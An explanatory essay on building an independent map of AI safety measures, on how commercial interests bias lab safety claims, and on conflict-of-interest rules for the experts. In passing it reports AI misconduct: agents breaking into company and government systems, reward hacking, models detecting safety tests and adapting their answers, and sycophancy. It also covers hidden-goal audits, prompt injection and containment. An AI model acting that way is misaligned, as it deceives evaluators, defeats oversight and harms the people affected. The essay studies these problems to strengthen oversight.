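# Building and stress-testing an independent map of AI safety measures for AGI and superintelligence

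## What a map of AI safety measures is, and the first attempts to make one

A map of AI safety measures is a catalogue that links the risks of advanced AI to the techniques, rules and institutions that might reduce them, and rates the evidence for each one. Governments can use it to decide what to demand of AI companies, and funders can use it to find neglected research. Several partial maps exist, the oldest from 2013. The most ambitious came from SAFE, a project of the Global Partnership on AI. In early 2025 it linked risks to measures in about 80 articles, but it made little progress in finding out which measures work.

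A safety measure is any technique, procedure, rule or institution that aims to lower the chance or the harm of an AI failure. Some authors call these measures "mitigations" or "solutions", though "solution" overstates what most of them can do. An alignment audit, in which examiners search a model for unintended goals or behaviour before a company releases it, is a technical measure. A law that forbids release without a safety certificate is a governance measure. The two kinds depend on each other, because a certificate is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and a company can skip a test that no rule requires.

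The hardest cases are AI systems that match or exceed people. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, the SAFE report (Hodes and Corruble, 2025), describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. An example is a single system that could write novels, design buildings and make scientific discoveries. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed people in nearly every intellectual task. The report connects ASI with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then does the same. A map of safety measures has to treat AGI and ASI separately because a measure may work for AGI and fail for ASI. An engineer who reads code written by an AGI before it runs has a fair chance of catching a fault, but nobody knows whether the same engineer could follow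 code written by an ASI. The frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models and are the companies nearest to building AGI or ASI.

Judging a measure also requires a threat model, a specific account of how harm would come about. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a scenario in which terrorists use an AI model to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than a billion dollars of damage. He and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center expect such an attack to involve either a poorly guarded commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Casper argues that system filters and user monitoring can make a model very secure against misuse if its developer controls every point of access. Open-weight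 models are hard to safeguard at all. A map that listed user monitoring as preventing misuse, without specifying the kind of model, would therefore mislead readers about open-weight models. An alignment audit would also do little to prevent such an attack, because the danger comes from the user.

A stress test is an attempt to find the conditions under which a measure fails. For the audit, researchers might train a hidden goal into a model and see whether the examiners find it. For the certificate law, they might ask what the labs would do if a rival country had no such law.

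### What the labs know and what they stand to gain

The people who know most about the safety of frontier models work for the companies that sell them. A lab's staff watch a model's training, read the internal test results and learn of failures before anyone outside. But the company has a financial interest in a favourable safety verdict, because an unfavourable one delays the model's sale.

According to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents built by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta broke into hundreds of American and Australian company and government computer systems in 2026, and OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models over safety concerns. Anthropic has warned investors, in the prospectus for its public share sale, that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Labs therefore do not always play down risk, though a company selling shares has good legal reasons to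 list whatever might go wrong. But a general warning to investors does a company much less harm than a finding that its next model is unfit for release, and people making a map have to weigh statements of the second kind.

Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, drew the obvious conclusion at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026. In the Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026), he argues that the organisation that builds a model should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe, and calls for independent reviews and common benchmarks. (He is not a disinterested party himself: the UAE, he told the same audience, is building its own open-source models.)

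The labs do not know the answer either. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes a finding from the report's more than 100 contributing experts that new capabilities are often difficult to predict, "even for developers". The experts also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and they say it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems. An independent mapmaker therefore needs facts from the labs but has to reach a verdict without the labs' help.

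### The SAFE project

In 2013 Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the proposals for avoiding an AGI catastrophe and sorted them into social constraints, external constraints on the AI system and internal constraints. Alexey Turchin turned their survey into a chart in 2015. He added categories for AI that helps make AI safe, for combinations of measures and for general requirements on any safety theory. He also separated simple measures with a known method from complex ones that still needed research.

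SAFE had governments behind it. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings together member countries and a pool of experts, and in mid-2024 it joined forces with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. The G7 governments had decided in October 2023 to work with GPAI on the safety of generative AI, and GPAI wrote SAFE, short for Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, into its work plan that December. GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*, a page from the office that ran it, lays out three steps:

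1. Identify: map all the initiatives and companies that focus on AI safety.
2. Assess and coordinate: judge how effective and feasible those initiatives are, and arrange collaboration.
3. Deploy: present solutions to GPAI's member countries and international partners.

The schedule left little room for the middle step. GPAI announced the Tokyo office only in July 2024. The office put out an open call to about 400 OECD and GPAI experts, and 18 joined. They held their first plenary in October, split into tracks on the technical safety of large language models, data governance and AGI, and met seven times in working groups. SAFE concluded its work at the end of the year, so the 18 experts had roughly three months to cover three subjects. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's page gives no selection criteria and no rule about pay or shares from AI companies. An open call does not by itself exclude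 people with a stake in the result.

Outside organisations did much of the research on the AGI track. Hodes and Corruble credit the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, as the lead research agency in charge of the literature review. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG), a public-policy school in Dubai, led the execution and supplied core resources. Apart Research and an AI safety institute in Beijing also contributed. Funding came from the Tokyo office, MBRSG and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

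No frontier lab is among those funders, which counts in the map's favour. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, publicly grades the labs. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the best overall mark was Anthropic's C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. A funder with that record has no commercial reason to flatter a lab, but it has other reasons to prefer some conclusions, and a careful reader would want those declared.

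The report on AGI safety is dated March 2025 but appeared on the OECD's website only that September, together with the *GPAI SAFE project report* (2025) on technical trustworthiness and data governance (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, *Publication of the SAFE Project Report*, 2025). Because GPAI had planned the AGI report before joining the OECD, the members of the two bodies did not have to approve it, and it does not represent their positions.

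### What SAFE delivered

The researchers read academic papers, industry white papers, technical reports and existing databases, and grouped what they found under malicious use, misalignment (AI systems that fail to follow human values or intentions) and negative externalities (side effects on society such as lost jobs). Each article follows a fixed template. An article on a risk contains a definition, the main drivers, related risks and links to measures against it. An article on a measure covers how it works, existing tools and techniques, known limitations, sub-measures and further reading. Articles on approaches still under development use a version of the same template, with a note on the state of the research. Tags show the type of harm, whether a measure applies before or after deployment, and the type of AI, including whether it is below or above human level. A policymaker can click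 from a broad risk to a specific one to find measures against it, or to identify a gap if there are none.

The links between risks and measures are the best part of the design, and any successor should keep them. The template has no field for the strength of the evidence or for who produced it. A complete entry on alignment audits could omit whether an audit has ever caught a misaligned model and, if so, whether the lab that reported it had audited itself.

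Hodes and Corruble contradict themselves about whether the mapping assesses effectiveness. In one FAQ answer they promise assessments wherever evidence exists. A page later they write that the mapping "primarily catalogs available solutions", with references to effectiveness studies where available, and advise anyone who wants to implement a measure to involve domain experts. The second answer fits the template much better, so by their own account they largely did not carry out the step that the plan called "assess".

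That is a practical problem, because Hodes and Corruble also suggest that policymakers use the map to see which risks existing measures already address well. A catalogue cannot show this. If it listed ten weak measures against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one strong measure against automated hacking, bioterrorism would look like the better-defended risk. An empty space on such a map is more informative than a crowded one, because it means that either nobody has proposed a measure or the researchers missed it.

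The size of the catalogue is also not quite clear. Hodes and Corruble count about 80 articles in total on risks and measures. At the launch, ITEdgeNews (2025) reported more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions. The higher figure may include individual tools within the articles, but neither source explains the difference.

The claim to be the "first comprehensive mapping" of safety solutions also needs a qualification. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (October 2024) had already catalogued both risks and measures for general-purpose AI, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) has since added a database of 831 mitigations from 13 documents. Who was first matters little, but with these collections available, the makers of a new map can spend less time collecting measures and more time assessing them.

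### GRASP and its offer to companies

After SAFE ended, the mapping continued as Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP), based at the Dubai school. The school launched GRASP in Paris on 9 February 2025 with support from the Future of Life Institute. Cyrus Hodes, who co-led SAFE and co-wrote its AGI report, leads GRASP as a fellow of the school, so the fullest published account of the map comes from the people who made it. In April 2025, NICT (2025), the Japanese research institute that houses GPAI's Tokyo office, presented the map as a toolkit for policymakers, investors and researchers, and announced that a memorandum of understanding with the school would follow that month.

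*AI safety solutions mapping*, a post on the OECD's AI website, describes how the work is divided. CeSIA supervises the technical side, builds the scheme of risks and measures, and automates the literature review. Experts from GPAI, the research organisation RAND, the Canadian AI institute Mila and elsewhere review the entries. The post, which predates the Paris launch, sorts the risks into eight areas, including loss of control and the race to build advanced AI, whereas the March 2025 report uses three broad categories. Against loss of control, the map lists monitoring systems that detect anomalies and containment that automatically isolates a system when it behaves worryingly. The post also guarantees access to "the most up-to-date and effective safety solutions", which a catalogue cannot do without systematic assessments.

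AI companies have a role in these early mapping efforts. SAFE set out to find approaches that would "derive from industry design and service-led principles". MBRSG's page *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness* lists AI development companies among the target participants and partnerships with leading tech companies among its aims. *AI safety solutions mapping* offers frontier labs a benchmark for their safety measures, startups a view of market opportunities and investors an overview of the field. It is fine for labs to be readers, and none of this is evidence that a company shaped an entry. But these descriptions include no rule against a company supplying information about its own product and then reviewing what the map says about it.

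The host also has commercial ties. In Zawya's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government leads regional dialogue on reskilling societies* (2026), a press release, the school's research director names Google among the partners of the centre that runs the mapping and other projects. MBRSG also conducted a study of AI adoption in Dubai with support from Microsoft. Neither company is listed as a funder of the map, but Google owns a frontier lab and Microsoft has long backed another. A map presented as independent should disclose such ties next to its findings.

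It is unconfirmed whether the database is still online and up to date. *AI safety solutions mapping* promised continuous updates, but Hodes and Corruble made the schedule depend on funding, and their report still has the placeholder "[insert website URL]" where the database's address should be. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center still listed the database on its page in January 2026, the press release on Zawya counted the mapping among the school's current projects in February, and MBRSG still presented GRASP as an initiative to "map, assess, and deploy" in April. None of the three gives the date of an update or the result of an assessment. If the map has not been updated, it is now badly out of date, because its entries on monitoring and containment predate the breaches of 2026, the cases a reader would want to check them against.

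### The tasks, in order

Whoever takes up the assessment that SAFE left undone has to start by learning how commercial interests distort safety claims, including through safety-washing, which means presenting work as making AI safer when it does little to that end. Only then can the organisers choose experts and funders who are independent of the labs, and they should do so before anyone drafts an entry. The experts decide what belongs on the map and grade the evidence for it. They question the labs without giving them a vote, then collect expert judgements and publish the disagreements. In the stress tests that follow, testers first examine the argument for each measure, both on its own and in combination with others, because an experiment is easy to misread when nobody has stated what it should show. They then run experiments on existing models. ASI does not exist yet, so they have to work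 out which results would carry over to it. Governance measures need a different kind of test, in which people play rival labs and states and have strong incentives to break the rules.

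## How commercial interests distort safety claims, and how to detect it

A lab can give a misleading picture of a model's safety without publishing anything false. In an alignment audit, the lab usually decides what the examiners look for, which tests they run, which results the public sees, what counts as "aligned" and who may examine the model. Any of these decisions can bias the conclusion in a way that outsiders can't detect by checking each published figure.

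Commercial interests can distort safety claims through the choice of question, which is easy to overlook. If examiners look for a hidden goal in a new model and find none, the lab can honestly report that. But a regulator needs to know whether the examiners would have found a hidden goal if there had been one, and only a stress test with a planted goal can show that. A lab can avoid having to report that its examiners failed such a test by not paying for one.

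Labs also choose the test, a problem that medicine shares. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covered 192 trials of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), and 189 of them reported only surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as cholesterol level that stand in for what patients care about, such as heart attacks. Most AI safety tests are surrogates too, because nobody can stage a catastrophe as an experiment, and a company can pick the surrogate that suits it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a 62.8% rate of reward hacking, which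 means exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. These figures cover different models and different faults, so a press release that gave only the first would be accurate even though it left out the reward hacking.

Companies can publish selectively without bad intent. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives legitimate reasons for keeping safety research private. A paper on a defence can teach attackers how to get round it, and a technique that makes models safer may also make them more capable, which would help competitors. Sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. Withholding results distorts the public record in the same way whatever the reason. If a lab audits ten models and publishes the three cleanest reports, readers will think its models are better than they are.

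A favorable definition of safety can distort a claim as much as a favorable test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out that common benchmarks for "alignment" measure whether people prefer a model's answers. People tend to prefer cleverer answers, so a lab can raise its alignment score by training a bigger model.

Control of access is harder to see from outside, and the best-documented case comes from tobacco. After a 1992 US government report on second-hand smoke, a Swiss subsidiary of Philip Morris looked for "independent" consultants to publish on the subject. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares two drafts of one resulting article with the published version. Company executives had commented formally on the first draft, and the conclusions changed. Readers rarely learn of such involvement. Of the 95 statin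 trials that declared industry funding, only 20 disclosed the sponsor's role, and in 19 of those the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed data or helped with the writing. An AI lab has the same opportunity to influence conclusions when it lends examiners a model and reads their report before anyone else.

### Measured effects of industry funding

For about 25 years, researchers have measured how industry funding affects medical studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual design, which is to sort the clinical trials of one class of drugs by funder and compare the outcomes. This works because most trial reports declare their funding and trials within a field are often similar enough to pool.

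*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pools 75 papers that compare industry-sponsored studies with others. Together, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to have favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a drug favoured it, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They could not tell whether sponsorship affects findings on harm, because only four papers had data and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

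Checking each study's methods is not enough to catch this bias, because the sponsored studies did not have worse methods. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to have adequate blinding, which keeps the people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. The flaws that standard checks look for therefore cannot explain the gap. A company can, for instance, run a trial with sound methods but test its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's.

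A company that picks its drugs well will fund more successful trials, which may explain part of the gap without any bias. But it would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Anyone assessing a lab's safety report should therefore read the results tables before the summary.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has newer figures, from 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are not typical, because successful treatments attract citations. The paper reports the difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes it sound much larger than the percentages do. An odds ratio compares odds, here 279 to 24 for industry-only funding and 85 to 21 for mixed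 funding, and it greatly overstates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common.

The same caution applies to a well-known finding about tobacco. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a review by authors with ties to the tobacco industry was "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful. If that were literally true, almost no independent reviewer could have reached that conclusion, so the figure is presumably an odds ratio. If 90% of the industry-linked reviews and 9% of the others had found no harm, the odds ratio would be about 90, but the industry-linked reviews would be only ten times as likely to find no harm.

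Even a tenfold difference would far exceed anything in the Cochrane review. One likely reason is that reviewers have more freedom than people who run a trial. Very few of the 106 articles used systematic methods, so most reviewers could choose which studies to discuss and how much weight to give them. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. People who write entries for a map of safety measures also review other people's work, so their situation is closer to the tobacco case than to a drug trial.

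### Why these figures may not carry over to AI

Funding bias can point in different directions, even within medicine. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) examined 63 animal studies of statins. The average benefit was 0.73 standard deviations in studies with industry funding and 1.99 in studies funded from other sources. Yet conclusions favoured the statin more often in studies with industry funding (18 of 19) than in studies without it (21 of 28).

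Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company gains by underestimating a drug's effect in animals, because it avoids paying for human trials that would fail, and by overestimating the effect in humans, because good results lead to approval. The evidence is thin, since industry alone had paid for only three of the studies, but the idea is a good reason to ask which result the company would have wanted from each AI test. A lab about to release a model wants a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, while a lab that sells security tools may want a high score on a test of hacking.

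AI also lacks the comparison group on which the medical estimates depend. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica notes, so there are few independent tests of the same models for comparison. Nobody knows AI's equivalent of the 1.27, which could be lower, such as 1.1, or much higher, such as 5.

The effect may be smaller in AI than in medicine, because an outsider can rerun a public benchmark on a released model far faster than anyone can repeat a drug trial. Reducing large-scale AI risks was also an important motive for the founders of all three leading labs, according to Delaney and colleagues, but they left values out of their analysis because the companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes grow. The effect could also be larger, because AI labs have mostly been free to set their own tests and pass marks, while a drug company has to satisfy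 a regulator before it can sell. The medical studies justify suspicion of company-funded results in general, but not marking down a lab's figures by any particular amount.

### What three labs chose to study

Commercial interests can also influence which research gets done. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper into the one category that fitted best.

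Thirty-one papers were about improving human feedback. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal workings into concepts that people understand. Ten covered robustness to unusual inputs, and nine covered safety evaluations. Power-seeking and honesty had three papers each. Inherently safe designs had two, as did unlearning, which removes a model's ability to do dangerous tasks. One paper dealt with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty to test safety techniques on them. No papers covered the risks of AI systems interacting or how to control a system that may be misaligned.

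In two and a half years, the three labs published only one paper on model organisms. That is a bad sign for audits, because auditing a model with a planted hidden goal is an experiment of this type.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a lab stands to gain from each kind of research. The work may improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, started as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. It belongs to the category with the most papers. They expected labs to keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design unless governments, philanthropists or academics stepped in. They did not include control of misaligned systems in that list, although they had counted no papers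 on it, so they evidently thought that labs would acquire a reason to work on it.

These counts are out of date, since they stop more than two years ago. They also leave out unpublished work, and the first version missed relevant papers because of a bug in the authors' code. But the authors published their code, list of papers and categories, so a mapping team could repeat the count and find out whether the labs did neglect those three areas.

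### Safety scores that track capability

Ren and colleagues study one form of safety-washing, in which people pass off capability improvements as safety progress. They describe three ways this happens. Companies report flattering metrics for public relations, especially under public pressure. Readers assume that whatever a safety team publishes must be about safety. And researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants, so academics with no tie to a lab can do it too.

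The paper's test for safety-washing checks whether the models with the best safety scores are simply the most capable ones. It has three steps:

1. Run a set of models on standard capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. Reduce each model's results to one capability score. The authors rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and variance, then found the weighted combination along which the models differ most (the first principal component). It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
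3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings.

Spearman's correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

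Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. If their safety ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, only the last two models differ, each by one place. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A lab could climb this safety ranking by making its model more capable in general. If the safety ranks are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. More capability would not reliably help there. (Five models are too few for a real test. Of the 120 possible orders, five give 0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in 24.)

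Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.4 as low. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is about as much a test of capability as a typical capability benchmark. The table gives some of the results for chat models. A higher score on each benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
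|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different social groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
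| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study track capability closely, and a benchmark's subject is a poor guide to whether they do. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions on which scores correlate with capability at −0.37 and another at 0.77. The BBQ paper presents the second set as a check on ordinary question-answering, but Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind reporting that set as a safety metric.

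Two measures of the same property can also differ because of their formulas. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score adds a second term to the squared calibration error, and this term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

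A high correlation between safety scores and capability undermines the claim that a new, larger model's better score reflects any special effort on safety. It does not prove that the safety property is unreal or that the benchmark is useless, since more capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions. Nor does it prove that a lab meant to deceive anyone. It also does not discredit a technique that raises one model's score while its capability stays the same, which is how a fair comparison should work.

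A low correlation proves even less, because a benchmark that assigned random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The strongly negative results are more informative, because more capable models knew more about biological weapons and were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. A lab therefore cannot assume that its next model will be safer because it is more capable.

The numbers come from 2024 models and can change. Ren and colleagues think ANLI, an older benchmark of tricky language questions, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82. They also go beyond their data in concluding that alignment theory, which reasons from large future risks to research problems, is "counterproductive". They tested benchmarks, and they concede that current alignment benchmarks miss the rare, dangerous cases that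 worry the theorists. Their study does not cover alignment audits. Applying their test to audits would require running the same audit on many models of different capability, and labs rarely give outsiders that access.

### Promises compared with conduct

Testing a company's commitments means recording what it promised and comparing that with what it did, because statistics cannot test them. People can detect a broken promise only if the promise was specific, and most of the labs' promises are weak by that standard.

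*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks, the policies that describe how each company will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores.

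The wording of the frameworks explains much of this. Most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or that they will act "as appropriate", and they often do not state who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall everywhere without any company breaking its commitments. The typical framework contains research directions for addressing loss of control but few actual safeguards against it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

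The law may encourage developers to write vague safety commitments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality. They also work for SaferAI and took their criteria from earlier work led by one of them, Siméon Campos. Readers who disagree with those criteria will disagree with the scores.

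The Future of Life Institute looks at companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the source of the grades mentioned earlier, seven volunteer experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity. No company scored higher than D+ there, and six of the nine failed. A company can therefore be fairly open about its safety work and still have very little protection in place against the dangers of AGI, let alone ASI.

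Meta's conduct conflicts most clearly with its promises. The reviewers found its written whistleblower policy reasonable, but Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars signatories from criticising the company. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. The institute concludes that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It also notes that four labs, including Anthropic, have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

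The Future of Life Institute's index mixes safety with willingness to answer questions. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and those four companies rank last. Their silence may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to report may prefer not to reply. Mistral told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Some reviewers also campaign on AI policy, and the institute publishes only average grades, so readers cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

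Neither set of marks is an absolute measure. Anthropic's 34% from Stelling and colleagues was for its framework alone, and the index later gave Anthropic a B− in the same area. Companies revise these documents, which may explain some of the gap, but the two assessments also use different standards. The ranking is more reliable, because Anthropic came first in both. The individual findings, such as whether Meta enforces such an agreement, are more useful still because anyone can check them, which isn't possible with a grade like C+.

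### Work that a lab would do for profit anyway

When a lab presents research as a contribution to safety, a useful test is whether the lab would have done it if nobody cared about safety. For example, labs would have reason to do feedback training anyway, because any company that sells chatbots wants them to be helpful and inoffensive. Such work may still reduce risk, but it is weak evidence that the lab would make sacrifices for safety, and extra funding for it will probably change little.

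Commercial and safety interests often coincide. A customer will not pay for an AI agent that deletes the wrong files, so the company has a strong reason to fix the fault, just as car makers profit from selling brakes that work. A map should therefore judge a measure by its effect, whatever the motive behind it.

But the argument depends on who is harmed by a failure. A company will fix a fault when customers notice it and can leave. The incentive is much weaker when the fault harms people who never bought the product, when it appears only under rare conditions, or when fixing it means delaying a release. All three may be true of a hidden goal in a very capable model. Users could be happy with such a model until it did something terrible, so their satisfaction would give the lab no reason to look for the goal.

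Labs also publish research that embarrasses them. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report from The Decoder summarised on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. This casts doubt on OpenAI's own test results, so a company interested only in a good verdict would have kept quiet. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credit Alibaba Cloud, which ranks near the bottom of their table, with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment.

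An admission of this kind deserves more trust than a lab's praise of its own model, since the lab had less reason to invent it. But the lab still chooses which faults to report. It may pick those it has already repaired or those that make its model look powerful, and outsiders do not know what else it found. For example, a report that auditors found a model's hidden goal is good evidence that alignment audits can succeed, but it does not show how many hidden goals they missed.

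## Choosing experts and funders free of the labs

The organisers of an independent map should write their conflict-of-interest rules before they look at any names. If they already want a particular expert, they will be tempted to decide that her shares in a lab don't matter. A conflict of interest is a tie, such as pay, shares or funding, that could bias a person's judgement or give others good reason to suspect bias. Saying that someone has one does not accuse them of anything. But the organisers still need rules even if they pick people who seem honest, because the medical studies found bias across thousands of trials and did not show which researchers were biased.

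### Ties to the labs, from strongest to weakest

The organisers can respond to an expert's tie to a lab by excluding the expert, by having the expert recuse from drafting, discussing or grading certain entries, or by publishing the tie and letting the expert work on everything. Disclosure alone is the easiest option but the least effective, because readers have to guess how far to discount the expert's judgement.

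| Tie to a frontier lab | Suggested rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A job there | Exclude | None while the job lasts |
| Shares or options | Exclude | Readmit after a full sale; ignore broad index funds |
| Consulting pay in the past three years | Exclude | Recuse if it was one small fee |
| A research grant | Recuse | Exclude if it pays the expert's salary |
| Free computing or special access to models | Recuse | Disclose if any researcher can get the same |
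| An employer that takes lab money | Recuse | Disclose if a small sum goes to another department |
| A funder whose wealth is largely lab shares | Recuse | Disclose if the employer has many other funders |
| Hopes of a job there | Disclose | Exclude during job talks |

The order roughly follows how much an expert could lose by giving an unwelcome verdict. An employee could lose a salary, while someone whose university gets a little lab money might lose nothing. Free computing ("compute credits") ranks higher than its cash value alone would put it, because some experiments on large models are impossible without it and the lab can refuse to renew it.

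Nobody can check whether an expert hopes to get a job or pay from a lab later. The organisers could therefore ask every expert, with or without ties to a lab, to promise not to accept either for a year after the map appears.

Recusal should cover the whole entry on a measure, not only the part about one company. An expert with a grant from a lab that has its own alignment audit method could help that lab by marking down a competitor's method, so she should stay out of the entire entry on audits.

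### Rules at other scientific bodies

Scientific bodies commonly make experts declare their interests, but they differ on who may read the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe the range in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, a standing committee reviews confidential declarations. At the World Health Organization (WHO), members' interests are disclosed before meetings and reports. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU, puts each expert's form in a searchable database.

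The WHO's cancer agency, IARC, can invite experts with a conflict of interest to a meeting as specialists. They share what they know but take no part in the final evaluation.

People may disclose more on confidential forms than on public ones, but outsiders then have to trust the committee that reads them. Since the map is meant to let outsiders check claims, its organizers should follow the European Medicines Agency and publish the forms, perhaps with sums of money in broad bands and without relatives' names.

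The EU has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. Nobody may serve on it while working for, or under contract with, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must also declare relevant circumstances of close relatives and update their declarations whenever their situation changes (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

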